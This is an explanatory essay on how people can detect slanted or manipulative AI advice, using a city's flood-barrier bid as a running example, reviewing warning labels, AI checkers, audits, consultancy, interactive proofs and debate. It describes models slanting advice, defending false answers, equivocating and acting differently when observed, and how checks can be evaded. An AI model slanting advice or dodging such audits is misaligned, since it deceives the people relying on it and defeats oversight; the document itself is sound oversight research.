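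The warnings changed people's decisions but did not make them more likely to identify manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Those who saw warnings flagged manipulative messages no more often than the others, and they did not report more manipulation afterwards. A city that tested a warning tool by asking its staff whether they felt more alert would therefore have missed the tool's benefit.

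### Why an explanation might work better than a label

A "Sponsored" label discloses an interest but does not show how it has affected the advice. To correct for that effect, the official would have to guess what an impartial adviser would have written, which she could not easily do because she had sought advice on a question she did not know how to answer. DISARM flagged a specific phrase and explained how it might be influencing her, so she could discount that phrase and still use the rest of the reply.

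Explaining the tactic may also change how people interpret a message. Smith and colleagues draw on the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a theory from consumer research that people who recognise an attempt to influence them can treat the message as a strategic move instead of neutral advice. Disclosure alone doesn't always have this effect and can backfire. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave biased advice too much weight after a disclosure, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

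The experiments do not prove that the explanation made the difference, because they differed in other ways. Shoppers are used to the word "Sponsored" and may barely notice it, whereas "manipulative" is an accusation. Most people have a strong reason to avoid a harmful investment but not a sponsored book. DISARM combined tags, explanations and a summary, which Smith and colleagues did not test separately. AI Watchdog reduced compliance while explaining much less, so a well-timed interruption may account for part of the effect. To settle the question, an experiment would need to give people the same slanted advice and randomly assign them either a label or an explanation.

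### False alarms when slant is rare

A warning tool must also avoid flagging sound advice. In the group with dismissable warnings, AI Watchdog raised an average of 4.1 alerts over the 18 turns in which the chatbot had no instructions to manipulate, and missed an average of 1.3 of the ten turns in which the chatbot had them. About 68% of its alerts were therefore correct, assuming the chatbot manipulated when instructed to and not otherwise. Human coders' findings mostly support that assumption, as they found manipulation in 88% of the turns they sampled where the researchers had planned it, and in 2% of the others.

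That 68% is as high as it is because more than a third of the turns were manipulative. If only 5% were, and the tool's error rates stayed the same, about 17% of its alerts would be correct.

Even a much better checker would have this problem. Suppose that 5% of answers are slanted, and that a checker flags 80% of the slanted answers and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are slanted and the checker flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound answers. The share of its flags that are right is

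40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

So an official who rejected every flagged recommendation would throw out more than two sound ones for each slanted one. The flags still help the official decide where to look, because the 135 flagged answers out of 1,000 include four-fifths of the slanted ones. Of the 865 unflagged answers, ten are slanted, or about 1.2%, compared with 5% of all answers before the check. Whether that is low enough depends on the decision. For a flood barrier, the official might want to examine an unflagged recommendation too.

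Reducing false alarms improves the flags' reliability more than catching more slant does. If the checker caught every slanted answer but still flagged 10% of the sound ones, only about 34% of its flags would be right. If it kept its 80% catch rate but flagged just 1% of the sound answers, about 81% would be right. False alarms may also make people heed the flags less. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people respond less to a security warning the more often they see it.

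### Checking advice against its sources

A checker has more information when it can compare the advice with the underlying evidence. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) ran a small test of how much this helps an AI checker. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer a question about why a research method had produced disappointing results. It argued for the correct explanation in some answers and for the wrong one, with varying aggressiveness, in others. Another instance of the same model then scored each answer from 0 (fair and balanced) to 100 (totally biased or misleading), without being told which instructions had produced it.

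The table shows average scores. In the first column of scores, the checker knew which explanation was right. In the second, it had the source documents, such as logs and research notes, but not the answer. In the last, it had only the adviser's text.

| Adviser's answer | Checker knew the right answer | Checker had only the sources | Checker had neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 | 29 | 41 |
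| Subtly slanted | 48 | 37 | 24 |
| Moderately slanted | 59 | 56 | 26 |
| Aggressively slanted | 64 | 63 | 31 |

Without the answer or the sources, the checker ranked the answers in the wrong order, rating the honest ones as the most biased. Levy and colleagues think this is because it had nothing to compare the claims with. A decision-maker who gave a chatbot only another chatbot's advice and asked whether it sounded biased might have the same problem.

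When the checker had the sources, it separated honest answers from aggressively slanted ones by 34 points, but from subtly slanted ones by only eight. It did much better when it knew the right answer, but a decision-maker who knew the answer would not need the adviser. These figures come from a single question, with 20 answers for each row, and the researchers noticed that detection varied between runs. The eight-point gap in particular could easily change with another question. The checker was also the same model as the adviser, so it may have missed errors that a different model would have caught.

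This is a reason for the official to get all ten engineering studies and the full cost estimate before she asks any checker about the advice. If she gives the checker only the studies the adviser cited, the advice can look perfectly accurate because its statements are true, even if the adviser's selection was one-sided.

### Showing people evidence instead of a verdict

A person can also use an AI checker as an assistant and make the final judgment herself. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what such an assistant should show her. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and compared people's ratings of each sentence's accuracy with labels from high-quality human raters. They also built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave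 a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict among the runs with valid output. They measured its confidence by the share of those runs that gave this verdict.

The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. It was less accurate when it was less confident. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of its runs agreed, its accuracy was 60.5%, while a majority vote of several people reached 71.3%. Using the AI's verdict where it was confident and the people's vote elsewhere raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

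The researchers then showed new groups of people different parts of the AI's output on those difficult sentences. People without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. No other display significantly improved accuracy, including those that gave people more information.

People who saw the AI's quotations, reasoning and verdict were right on about 85% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. But they did worse than people without help on the sentences it had misjudged, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Adding a confidence score did not prevent this. Showing the verdict alone also helped when the AI was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong, but the overall gain was too small to be significant. A pair of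 write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts made no significant difference, whether the AI was right or wrong.

People who saw only the search results and quotations were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly. On those it had misjudged, they were right 64.0% of the time, slightly but not significantly more often than people without help (61.5%). One likely reason is that the quotations can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them, and people who don't see a verdict have to draw their own. When the researchers combined these people's votes with the AI's more confident verdicts, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

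The benefit did not last. By a later round, the participant pool had more practice, and individuals without help scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. On the difficult sentences, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate than having no help. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers need to keep adapting the assistance as people improve. An organisation might also do better to train its reviewers than to show them the AI's verdict.

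This kind of assistant would mainly help the official catch false statements, because it checks one sentence at a time. The AI in this experiment also made only honest mistakes. A slanted assistant could select real quotations that all favored one side, and the official would have no verdict showing which side that was.

### Second opinions from other AI advisers

People can try to guard against the slant of any one AI adviser by asking several. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people recruited online in Japan. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. For each prediction, they answered once, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. The advisers were decision trees, a simple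 kind of statistical model, and each was correct on exactly 70% of the cases. GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% with one adviser to 73.7% with three, and accuracy in predicting second dates rose by a similar amount. The difference on reoffending was not significant. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

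Agreement among the advisers made people more willing to abandon a correct answer. On the income task, participants who were right at first kept their answer 60% of the time when two of the three advisers were wrong, but 21% of the time when all three were. The figures were 75% and 42% for the reoffending task, and 65% and 32% for the dating task. Unanimous advisers also persuaded more people to correct their mistakes. On the income task, participants who were wrong at first switched to the right answer 90% of the time when the advisers were unanimous and 46% when they were split.

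Deferring to a unanimous panel is reasonable if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time on a question with two options, and their errors are independent. All three will be right in 34.3% of cases (0.7³) and all three will be wrong in 2.7% (0.3³). So when they agree, they are right about 93% of the time.

Now suppose the advisers are related and share most of their errors. On 20% of questions they all give the same wrong answer, and on the remaining 80% each errs independently one time in eight. Each adviser is still right 70% of the time. But all three are right in 53.6% of cases and all three are wrong in 20.2%, so when they agree they are right only about 73% of the time. The official learns almost nothing from the second and third opinions, though the advisers' agreement would probably feel as convincing to her as before.

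Language models can share errors because they learned from much the same text or because the same developer built them. Two copies of a model will also share any slant from its training. Models from different developers can lean the same way when they have the same instructions. Most of the models in the airline experiment favoured the sponsored flights, so an official who consulted several of them through the same booking company would mostly have received the same slanted recommendation. Tsuchiya and Baba did not test this kind of shared slant, and their participants' results with decision trees may not carry over to long conversations with chatbots.

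A second adviser is more useful if it has a different owner and different training, and if the official gives it the evidence herself. She can then use any disagreement to decide what to investigate. For example, someone who heard the two models' conflicting answers about Uyghur detention camps would have known what to check, though not which model was right. But when five advisers split three to two, participants in the experiment were no more accurate after the advice than before, possibly because they were confused about whom to follow.

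### Auditing past answers

Labels and warnings concern the advice at hand, whereas auditors examine many answers to judge whether the adviser is reliable in general. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects or stops individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people examine results collected over days or weeks and change the system. The city could have auditors draw a random sample of the adviser's past answers, work out the correct answers without its help, and compare the two.

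If a share *p* of answers is slanted and the auditors recognise every slanted answer they examine, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of answers are slanted, auditing 59 randomly chosen answers gives about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of finding at least one slanted answer. If only 1% are slanted, the same chance requires 299 audits. If auditors recognise only four out of five slanted answers, the number of audits needed at the 5% rate rises from 59 to 74.

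By the same arithmetic, random checks of a long piece of advice are good at catching slant spread over many items but can easily miss slant concentrated in one. Checking 59 of the 1,024 items in the cost estimate, at ten minutes each, would take the official about ten hours. If 5% of the items were slanted, she would very probably find one. But if the whole recommendation depended on a single false item, her chance of checking it would be less than 6%.

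Auditors are more likely to find slanted answers if they know which questions an owner has a stake in. Suppose those questions make up a tenth of the total and contain all of the slanted 5%. Half of the answers to them are then slanted, and five random audits among them have a 97% chance of finding one. That is far fewer than 59 audits, but it works only if the auditors have guessed correctly whose interest the slant serves. A sample drawn from all questions can also catch slants that nobody suspected.

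Honest advisers make mistakes too, so a wrong answer does not prove slant. The direction of the errors is better evidence. If an honest adviser's mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt its owner, all ten mistakes in a set of ten would favour the owner only about once in a thousand audits. Slanted advice can also be right by luck, and auditors who compare only the final recommendation with the truth will miss those cases.

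A clean audit doesn't prove that an adviser is impartial either. Finding no slant in 59 answers is good evidence that fewer than 5% are slanted, but the answer about the flood barrier could still be one of them. An adviser may also behave differently when it appears to be observed, as some models did in the peer-preservation tests. Auditors can reduce this risk by sampling answers the adviser has already given to real users, instead of using test questions it may be able to recognise.

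These checks all depend on having a ground truth and someone able to establish it. Gaube and colleagues point out that people can catch errors only if the errors are detectable and the people are able to identify them, and that human oversight is impossible in some settings. Auditors cannot check a forecast until the outcome is known, and they cannot check a value judgment at all. If nobody can follow the adviser's calculations, auditors may have to rely on another AI whose answers they cannot verify either. If the adviser's owner will not release its records or the evidence it used, auditors have nothing to compare.

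Auditors can sometimes test for slant without knowing the right answer. They could give the adviser the two bids again with only the companies' names exchanged. If its recommendation followed the name, the adviser would have revealed a preference that the evidence could not justify. The test would miss an adviser that favoured a particular design rather than a particular company, because the design would stay with its bid. Auditors would also need access to the adviser under conditions that its owner does not control, and a city might have to insist on that access before it signs the contract.

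## Questioning a single AI adviser

The official can also question the adviser herself. Researchers study this situation with consultancy. On a question with two possible answers, it runs as follows:

1. The experimenter picks one of the two answers at random, and the adviser has to defend it.
2. The adviser presents its case.
3. The judge asks questions and the adviser replies, for as many turns as the rules allow.
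4. The judge estimates how likely the adviser's answer is to be correct.

If B were drawn, the adviser would argue for bid B even if A were clearly better. The random draw stops judges from scoring well by deferring, because a judge who always agreed with the adviser would be right only half the time.

### Letting the adviser choose its answer

In open consultancy, the adviser chooses its answer instead of being assigned one, just as the official's adviser chose bid A. Roger (2024) proposed this method in *Open consultancy* as a way to get correct answers even from an adviser that may be working against its user. During training, the adviser picks an answer and justifies it, and its reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. After training, the user accepts whichever answer the adviser picks.

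The training is supposed to make this apparent deference safe. In the earlier example, the official learned almost nothing from a convincing case, because the adviser could make one 95% of the time for the better bid and 90% of the time for the worse one. But an adviser that had learned to be as convincing as possible would pick the better bid every time, because its case would be convincing more often. Roger argues more generally that open consultancy gives the correct answer whenever the best case for that answer is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, provided the adviser knows which is which.

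The same reasoning works against the judge if the false case is more convincing. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the adviser persuaded people of false answers slightly more often than of true ones. Training an adviser on such listeners would push it towards the false answer wherever that answer was easier to argue. If the two cases were equally convincing, an adviser could pick the wrong answer every time without losing any reward, while choosing at random would be right half the time.

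Akbir Khan, a researcher who had commented on Roger's draft, thinks equally convincing cases for opposite answers will be common. A capable adviser can write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who sees only one of them may accept it. If she sees both, she has to choose between them, and comparing them helps her. Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably do less well than debate with very capable AI systems, but thought it was unclear for which tasks the difference would start to matter.

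Roger also describes cases where open consultancy should do better than debate. Suppose a judge's reaction to any argument is mostly random, and true arguments are more convincing on average by a fifth of the typical random variation. In a debate, a judge who hears both sides once and picks the more convincing one will be right about 56% of the time. In open consultancy, an adviser that cannot predict the random part does best by always defending the truth, so its choice is always right. The example assumes that hearing two arguments side by side does not change how convincing either one is, which Khan disputes.

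### Why open consultancy is hard to beat

Open consultancy resembles the way people already use AI. Chatbots choose their own answers, and Roger notes that training on human ratings rewards them for much the same thing, since raters tend to like answers that convince them. (Ratings also reward other qualities, such as politeness, and developers sometimes know the right answers.)

It also sets a higher standard for other protocols. Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time. A protocol that raises judges' accuracy from 60% under assigned consultancy to 80% would look like a success, but the judges would have done better by deferring to the adviser. One of the researchers behind the original consultancy experiments defended the random draw in a reply to Roger. They wanted to measure how much useful information a judge gets from a protocol, which is harder when the judge starts with an answer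 that is 90% reliable.

Many experiments don't train the adviser to be convincing, a step Roger considers essential. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, let the adviser choose its answer without this training, as did Recchia and colleagues. Recchia and colleagues report that even this weaker version is difficult to beat reliably. These results therefore don't show whether an adviser under pressure to convince would still choose the truth.

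### What questions can expose

An official using open consultancy does not have to ask anything. If she does ask questions, she can look for contradictions, claims without a source, and statements she can test. She might ask for the total cost of bid B and later for the itemized costs, to see whether they add up to it. She could also ask which study reports a problem with B's gates, and on which page, and then read that page.

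*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) automated this kind of questioning. One language model, the examiner, received a factual claim that another model had made and wrote questions about it. The second model answered them one at a time. The examiner could ask follow-up questions for up to five turns and then had to label the claim correct or incorrect. It had no reference material, so it could catch an error only by using its own knowledge and the other model's answers.

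The researchers tested this on 1,000 questions from each of four sets. When ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) examined its own claims three times and took a majority vote, it caught between 76% and 84% of the false claims, depending on the set. Between 82% and 87% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of the false claims. Without follow-up questions, the share of false claims that GPT-3 caught fell by 6 to 10 percentage points.

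In about 60% of 96 transcripts reviewed, the examiners reworded the original question to see whether the answer changed. In about 30%, they asked for evidence. In most cases where ChatGPT correctly rejected a claim, it had asked about something that would have to be true for the claim to be true. It also split claims into parts. For example, to check which of the four children in a C. S. Lewis novel was the second oldest, it asked for their birth order and ages.

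The method failed mostly when the model's answers agreed with its original error. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six). When asked how many vertices an octahedron has, it again said eight and described them. The examined model gave wrong answers to the examiner's questions in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in these cases the model had learned many false facts that fit together.

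A slanted adviser could be harder to expose than these models were. During questioning, they were told only to answer questions about the claim, not to protect a false one. An adviser trained to defend bid A might be more careful to keep its answers consistent. If it had misled only by leaving out studies that favour B, its answers could all be true and consistent.

Later research has refined the method without removing this weakness. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a system that turns simple statements from a model's explanation into yes-or-no questions. In one example, a model explained that a Jewish guest at a charity dinner was giving items and a Sikh guest was giving information, then answered that the Sikh guest was the one "giving". The system asked whether donating items implies giving items, since a yes would contradict the answer. In the best version,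 45% of the planned questions got full marks from at least two of three human raters, compared with 38% when a language model wrote the questions unaided. The raters judged the questions, not how many errors they exposed, and the test used only 20 starting questions. Villa and colleagues warn that a consistent explanation need not be the real reason for an answer.

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) finds that checking a model against itself fails when the model is overconfident about a false claim. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) adds a second model, but consults it only when the first model's answers leave the case ambiguous, so the second model might never check a false answer that the first repeats every time.

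### Questioning an earlier copy

An adviser can also avoid contradicting itself by being vague and deciding what it meant once it sees where the questions are going. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, encountered this problem at OpenAI when they had people debate physics questions before a judge. One dishonest debater argued that when trapped air escapes from a floating iceberg, "the iceberg" displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water, but that need not make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the ice and air together displaced more water, but they don't. The debater switched between these two meanings of "the iceberg" depending on which step the opponent attacked.

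To prevent this, the researchers let a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment it wrote the disputed claim. The copy has not seen anything said since, so it cannot adapt its answer. The questioner can ask, say, ten times and show the judge the most useful reply. A dishonest debater must then either stick to one meaning, which leaves a flaw to attack, or give conflicting answers. A debater who refuses to commit to any meaning cannot easily use the claim later, because the questioner can quote the evasive reply.

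People cannot copy themselves, so Barnes and colleagues designed a version for teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the others debate. If a debater suspects that the opponent has adapted an answer, the opponent's partner returns, sees only the debate up to the disputed claim, and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then compares the two answers and wins the debate by correctly guessing which came from the partner who was outside. The researchers had not tested this version. They found copying promising in several practical examples but did not measure its effect.

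An official can easily copy an AI adviser if she can restart the conversation from a saved point. She could then ask several copies whether "the cost of bid B" includes 30 years of maintenance, before anything in the conversation shows why that matters. But she would have to know which phrase to question. In the original design, the questioner is as well informed as the opponent and can see where the argument is weak, whereas the official cannot follow the hydraulic model. The copies also share everything the adviser learned in training, so they will give the same false answer if training has already settled it.

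### Accepting a claim only after it passes checks

An *interactive proof* is a procedure from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. Its rules limit how often the verifier accepts a false claim or rejects a true one. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt the idea to a person who questions an AI adviser and may make mistakes while checking its answers. They note that in earlier consultancies between people, judges often erred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. They therefore make acceptance depend only on passed checks, however persuasive the adviser is.

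The claim under review stays the same throughout. In each round, the person chooses something to check, asks the adviser for the details and carries out the check. She rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed. If she runs out of rounds first, she rejects it. She may ask for clarification, but this uses up a round and does not count as evidence.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of an AI that claims its conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists everything that must be true for the claim to hold, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and draws items at random to check. If a speaker, Lee, has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, drawing that item exposes the conflict whatever the AI says. With *J* items on the list and at least one conflict, each draw has at least a 1 in *J* chance of finding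 one.

The guarantee depends on two numbers. Let *q* be the highest probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and *c* the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim is certain to fail only if the check would expose it and the person makes no mistake, so the probability that it passes is at most

*r* = 1 − *c* × (1 − *q*)

The evidence for the claim starts at 1. Each passed check divides it by *r*, and a failed check sets it to zero. If the person will tolerate a probability *δ* of accepting a false claim, she accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/*δ*, which is 20 for a tolerance of 5%.

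If a claim is false, the evidence for it cannot grow on average, because it increases by a factor of 1/*r* with probability at most *r* and otherwise drops to zero. Similarly, a gambler who starts with $1 and plays games that are never in her favour has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The probability of accepting a false claim is therefore at most *δ*, whatever strategy the adviser uses.

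True claims have a separate guarantee. If an honest adviser gives an adequate answer with probability at least *a* in each round, a true claim passes *n* checks with probability at least (*a* × *c*)ⁿ. This assumes the person has time for enough rounds to reach the threshold.

Suppose a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability 0.3. A false claim then passes five independent checks with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. But if the person gets one check in ten wrong, and her mistakes make true claims fail, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of true claims will pass all five. Her mistakes can also let false claims through, which raises the probability that a false claim passes a single check from 0.3 to as much as 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37.

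| Checks required | False claims accepted, perfect checking | False claims accepted, 10% of checks done wrongly | True claims accepted, 10% of checks done wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% | 90% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.1% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 0.7% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.005% | 35% |

The columns for faulty checking show the worst case, in which every mistake leads the official to accept a false claim or reject a true one. If she adds checks, she will accept fewer false claims but reject more true ones, so rejecting a claim in this protocol does not show that it is false.

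### When the checks are not independent

The 0.0024 figure holds only if passing one check does not make a false claim more likely to pass the next. Suppose that for 20% of false claims the adviser has a cover story good enough to pass every check, and that the others pass each check with probability 0.125. A false claim still passes any single check with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, but it passes all five with probability of about 0.2, which is more than 80 times 0.0024.

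After passing one check, the claim probably has a good cover story, so its chance of passing the second is about 71%. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues allows dependent checks, but it requires the limit on false passes to hold after every possible conversation. In this example, a limit of 0.3 fails at the second check. Asking an adviser five questions about the same forged test report would be a similar mistake.

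The schedule example avoids the problem because the organizer draws a new item at random each time and compares it with records the AI cannot change. She can also follow up on suspicious answers, as long as she still makes some random draws with a probability fixed in advance. The follow-up questions don't count toward her calculated chance of catching a false claim, because nobody knows how often they would catch one.

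### How many checks a person can afford

The protocol needs many random checks when only one item on a long list may be wrong. For a schedule with 100 requirements, an organizer who performs 90% of checks correctly and accepts a 5% risk would need 332 passed checks. If she drew at random in only a fifth of the rounds, she would need 1,663. Zhang and colleagues point out that checking all 100 items once would be enough if she made no mistakes. The flood-barrier estimate has 1,024 items, and even with perfect checking the official would need 3,067 random draws to rule out a single false item at the same level of risk, about three times as many checks as going through the whole list once.

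Some mathematical claims are easier to check. Suppose an AI claims to have multiplied two large matrices, or tables of numbers. The person can multiply the claimed product by a random string of zeros and ones, then multiply the same string by the second original matrix and that result by the first, and compare the two answers. If the claimed product is wrong, each such check has at least a 50% chance of exposing it, however the errors are arranged.

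Zhang and colleagues use this test to show that several small checks can be safer than one complete check. In their example, a person who repeats the whole multiplication makes a mistake 6.2% of the time, which exceeds a 5% limit on false acceptance. With the same total effort, five random comparisons accept a false result at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91% of the time. But the researchers chose the mental effort figures themselves. If the whole multiplication took half the effort they assumed, it would also meet both targets and accept true results more often than the small checks.

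They did not test the protocol with people. They cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable. Comparing two times in a schedule is much easier than judging a step in an argument, so *c* may be high for the first task and too low to be useful for the second.

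### A test with two AI models

Zhang and colleagues reported simulations in which one AI model, the adviser, defended an answer and a weaker or rival model, the verifier, questioned it. The test questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. The table shows how often the adviser kept its first answer and the verifier accepted it.

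| Questions | Adviser and verifier | Accepted when false | Accepted when true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
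| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted true answers from Sonnet far more often than false ones. On the harder exam, it accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones, so a user would have learned nothing useful from its approval. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and questioned only the parts it partly understood. The official may have the same problem with the hydraulic studies.

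The researchers also showed Sonnet the right answers to GPQA Diamond questions and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences, and 9% when Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model, though the difference could be due to chance. Haiku accepted more of Sonnet's honest mistakes, at 15%. One likely reason is that honest mistakes cluster on hard questions, where Haiku also struggles, while the deliberate ones covered the whole set.

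These runs do not test the theorem, because the verifier model chose its own questions, performed no prescribed checks and used no evidence threshold. It could therefore accept a claim because the defence sounded good.

### Which claims the official could check this way

The protocol needs a claim that is definitely true or false and a complete list of what would make it true. "Every price in the estimate matches the supplier's quotation" qualifies if the city has the quotations, but "Bid A is better" does not. The official should write the list from the records herself, because the adviser could leave out items that would fail. Checking the prices this way would not catch an error in the quotations themselves.

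The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim. The adviser could revise its estimate after each rejection. If the official reviewed ten false versions, and each review independently carried a 5% risk of accepting a false estimate, she would have about a 40% chance of accepting at least one. Zhang and colleagues do not control for such repeated attempts.

An adviser could answer truthfully but lay out the records so confusingly that the official makes more mistakes. To guard against this, she would have to measure her error rate on confusing answers as well as clear ones, rather than rely on an average over ordinary cases.

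As Zhang and colleagues describe it, *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses an efficient algorithm to verify claims. The algorithm occasionally asks a person for a judgment, and a few of these judgments are enough to catch a wrong claim. The paper's mathematics defines the correct answer by those judgments, so it doesn't allow for the person being mistaken.

### Training advisers to give checkable answers

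A developer can also make checking easier by changing how the adviser writes. In *prover–verifier games*, which Anil and colleagues introduced to machine learning in a 2022 paper, a developer trains a strong model to produce answers that a weaker verifier can check. Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that this training also made solutions easier for people with limited time to check. Training on approval, by contrast, can reward an answer for looking right. However, the 2024 study did not establish an upper limit on the chance that a person checking a particular solution would accept it if it were false.

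Later researchers have tried to provide such limits. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) studied when the stable outcomes of these games amount to valid proof systems. Amit and colleagues (2025) developed *Self-Proving Models*, which learn to convince a fixed verifier written by hand. After training, the verifier questions the model about each answer before someone uses it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the limit on false acceptance holds against any model, including a dishonest one. The model's success in proving its correct answers is only an average over the kind of questions it meets, so it may be unable to prove a particular correct answer. Someone must also write the verifier in advance, which is much easier for a calculation than for a choice between two flood barriers.

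## Debate between two AI advisers before a human judge

When the official questions a single adviser, she has to find the flaws in its case herself. In a debate, a second adviser looks for them. It can read the hydraulic studies that she cannot follow, and it wins only if she rejects the first adviser's answer.

### One debate about the flood barrier

Suppose the city gives two AI advisers the full cost estimate and all ten engineering studies. It draws lots to decide which adviser defends which bid, and neither may concede. The debate could then go like this:

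1. Both advisers write an opening statement without seeing the other's. The adviser for bid A quotes the estimate to show that A is 8% cheaper.
2. Software compares every quotation with the documents and marks those that match word for word.
3. Each adviser answers the other. The adviser for B quotes a footnote showing that A's price excludes pump maintenance after the tenth year. The adviser for A replies that B's gates will need new seals by then, and quotes a study that gives the cost.
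4. The official may put a question to either adviser. The exchange continues for a fixed number of rounds or until she ends it.
5. She gives her verdict as a probability, such as 70% for bid B.

Experiments differ in how the advisers take turns and in what the judge may do. If the advisers alternate, whoever speaks second has the last word in each round. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had both sides write at the same time in every round, because their earlier research had found that alternating turns can favour the second speaker. Some experiments let the judge ask questions, while in others she only reads the finished transcript.

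### Why the truth might have an advantage

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), based on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. An adviser defending a false claim has to keep it consistent with every document and with everything it has already said, while its opponent needs only one contradiction that the official can see. If the adviser for A claims that B's gates failed a pressure test, the adviser for B can quote the page that records a pass.

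If the hypothesis is right, a convincing case is better evidence in a debate than in a consultancy, because an opponent weakens the case for the worse bid more than the case for the better one.

It might not work out that way. Refuting a one-sentence false claim can take three pages, and the refutation is useless if the official can't follow it. An opponent can also attack a true claim with a false objection. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the topic, the judge and the rules, so researchers have to measure it. Some versions of debate have stricter rules that come with mathematical guarantees, but the experiments below used ordinary argument.

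### Early experiments with a hidden text

In the first experiments, published in two 2022 papers, Parrish and colleagues tested short debates about hard reading-comprehension questions. People wrote the arguments, and each side had one turn in the first paper and two in the second. Neither format helped judges answer more accurately.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) allowed longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In each turn, a debater wrote up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software guaranteed were genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. Because the stories were fictional, judges had almost no relevant knowledge beforehand, and in 91% of debates they began within five percentage points of even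 odds.

Nineteen people at New York University, most of them student competitive debaters, served as both debaters and judges. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the 154 debates between people and in 74% of the 96 consultancies with a human consultant. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04). The researchers had also added consultancy partway through the study, so the two formats differed in timing and participants. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. Judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story in a debate, which suggests that they relied on the arguments instead of piecing the story together from quotations.

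The judges competed for the best average score, which the researchers calculated as

log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × *t*

Here *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer in the end, and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. The logarithm rewards judges for reporting how sure they really are. A judge who is 70% sure can expect about −0.88 if she reports 70%, but −1.35 if she reports 95%, because a confident mistake lowers the score so much. A judge who answers 50% at the start and stops there scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with people, so they would have scored better by skipping the consultancy, even though they were right three times out of four after it.

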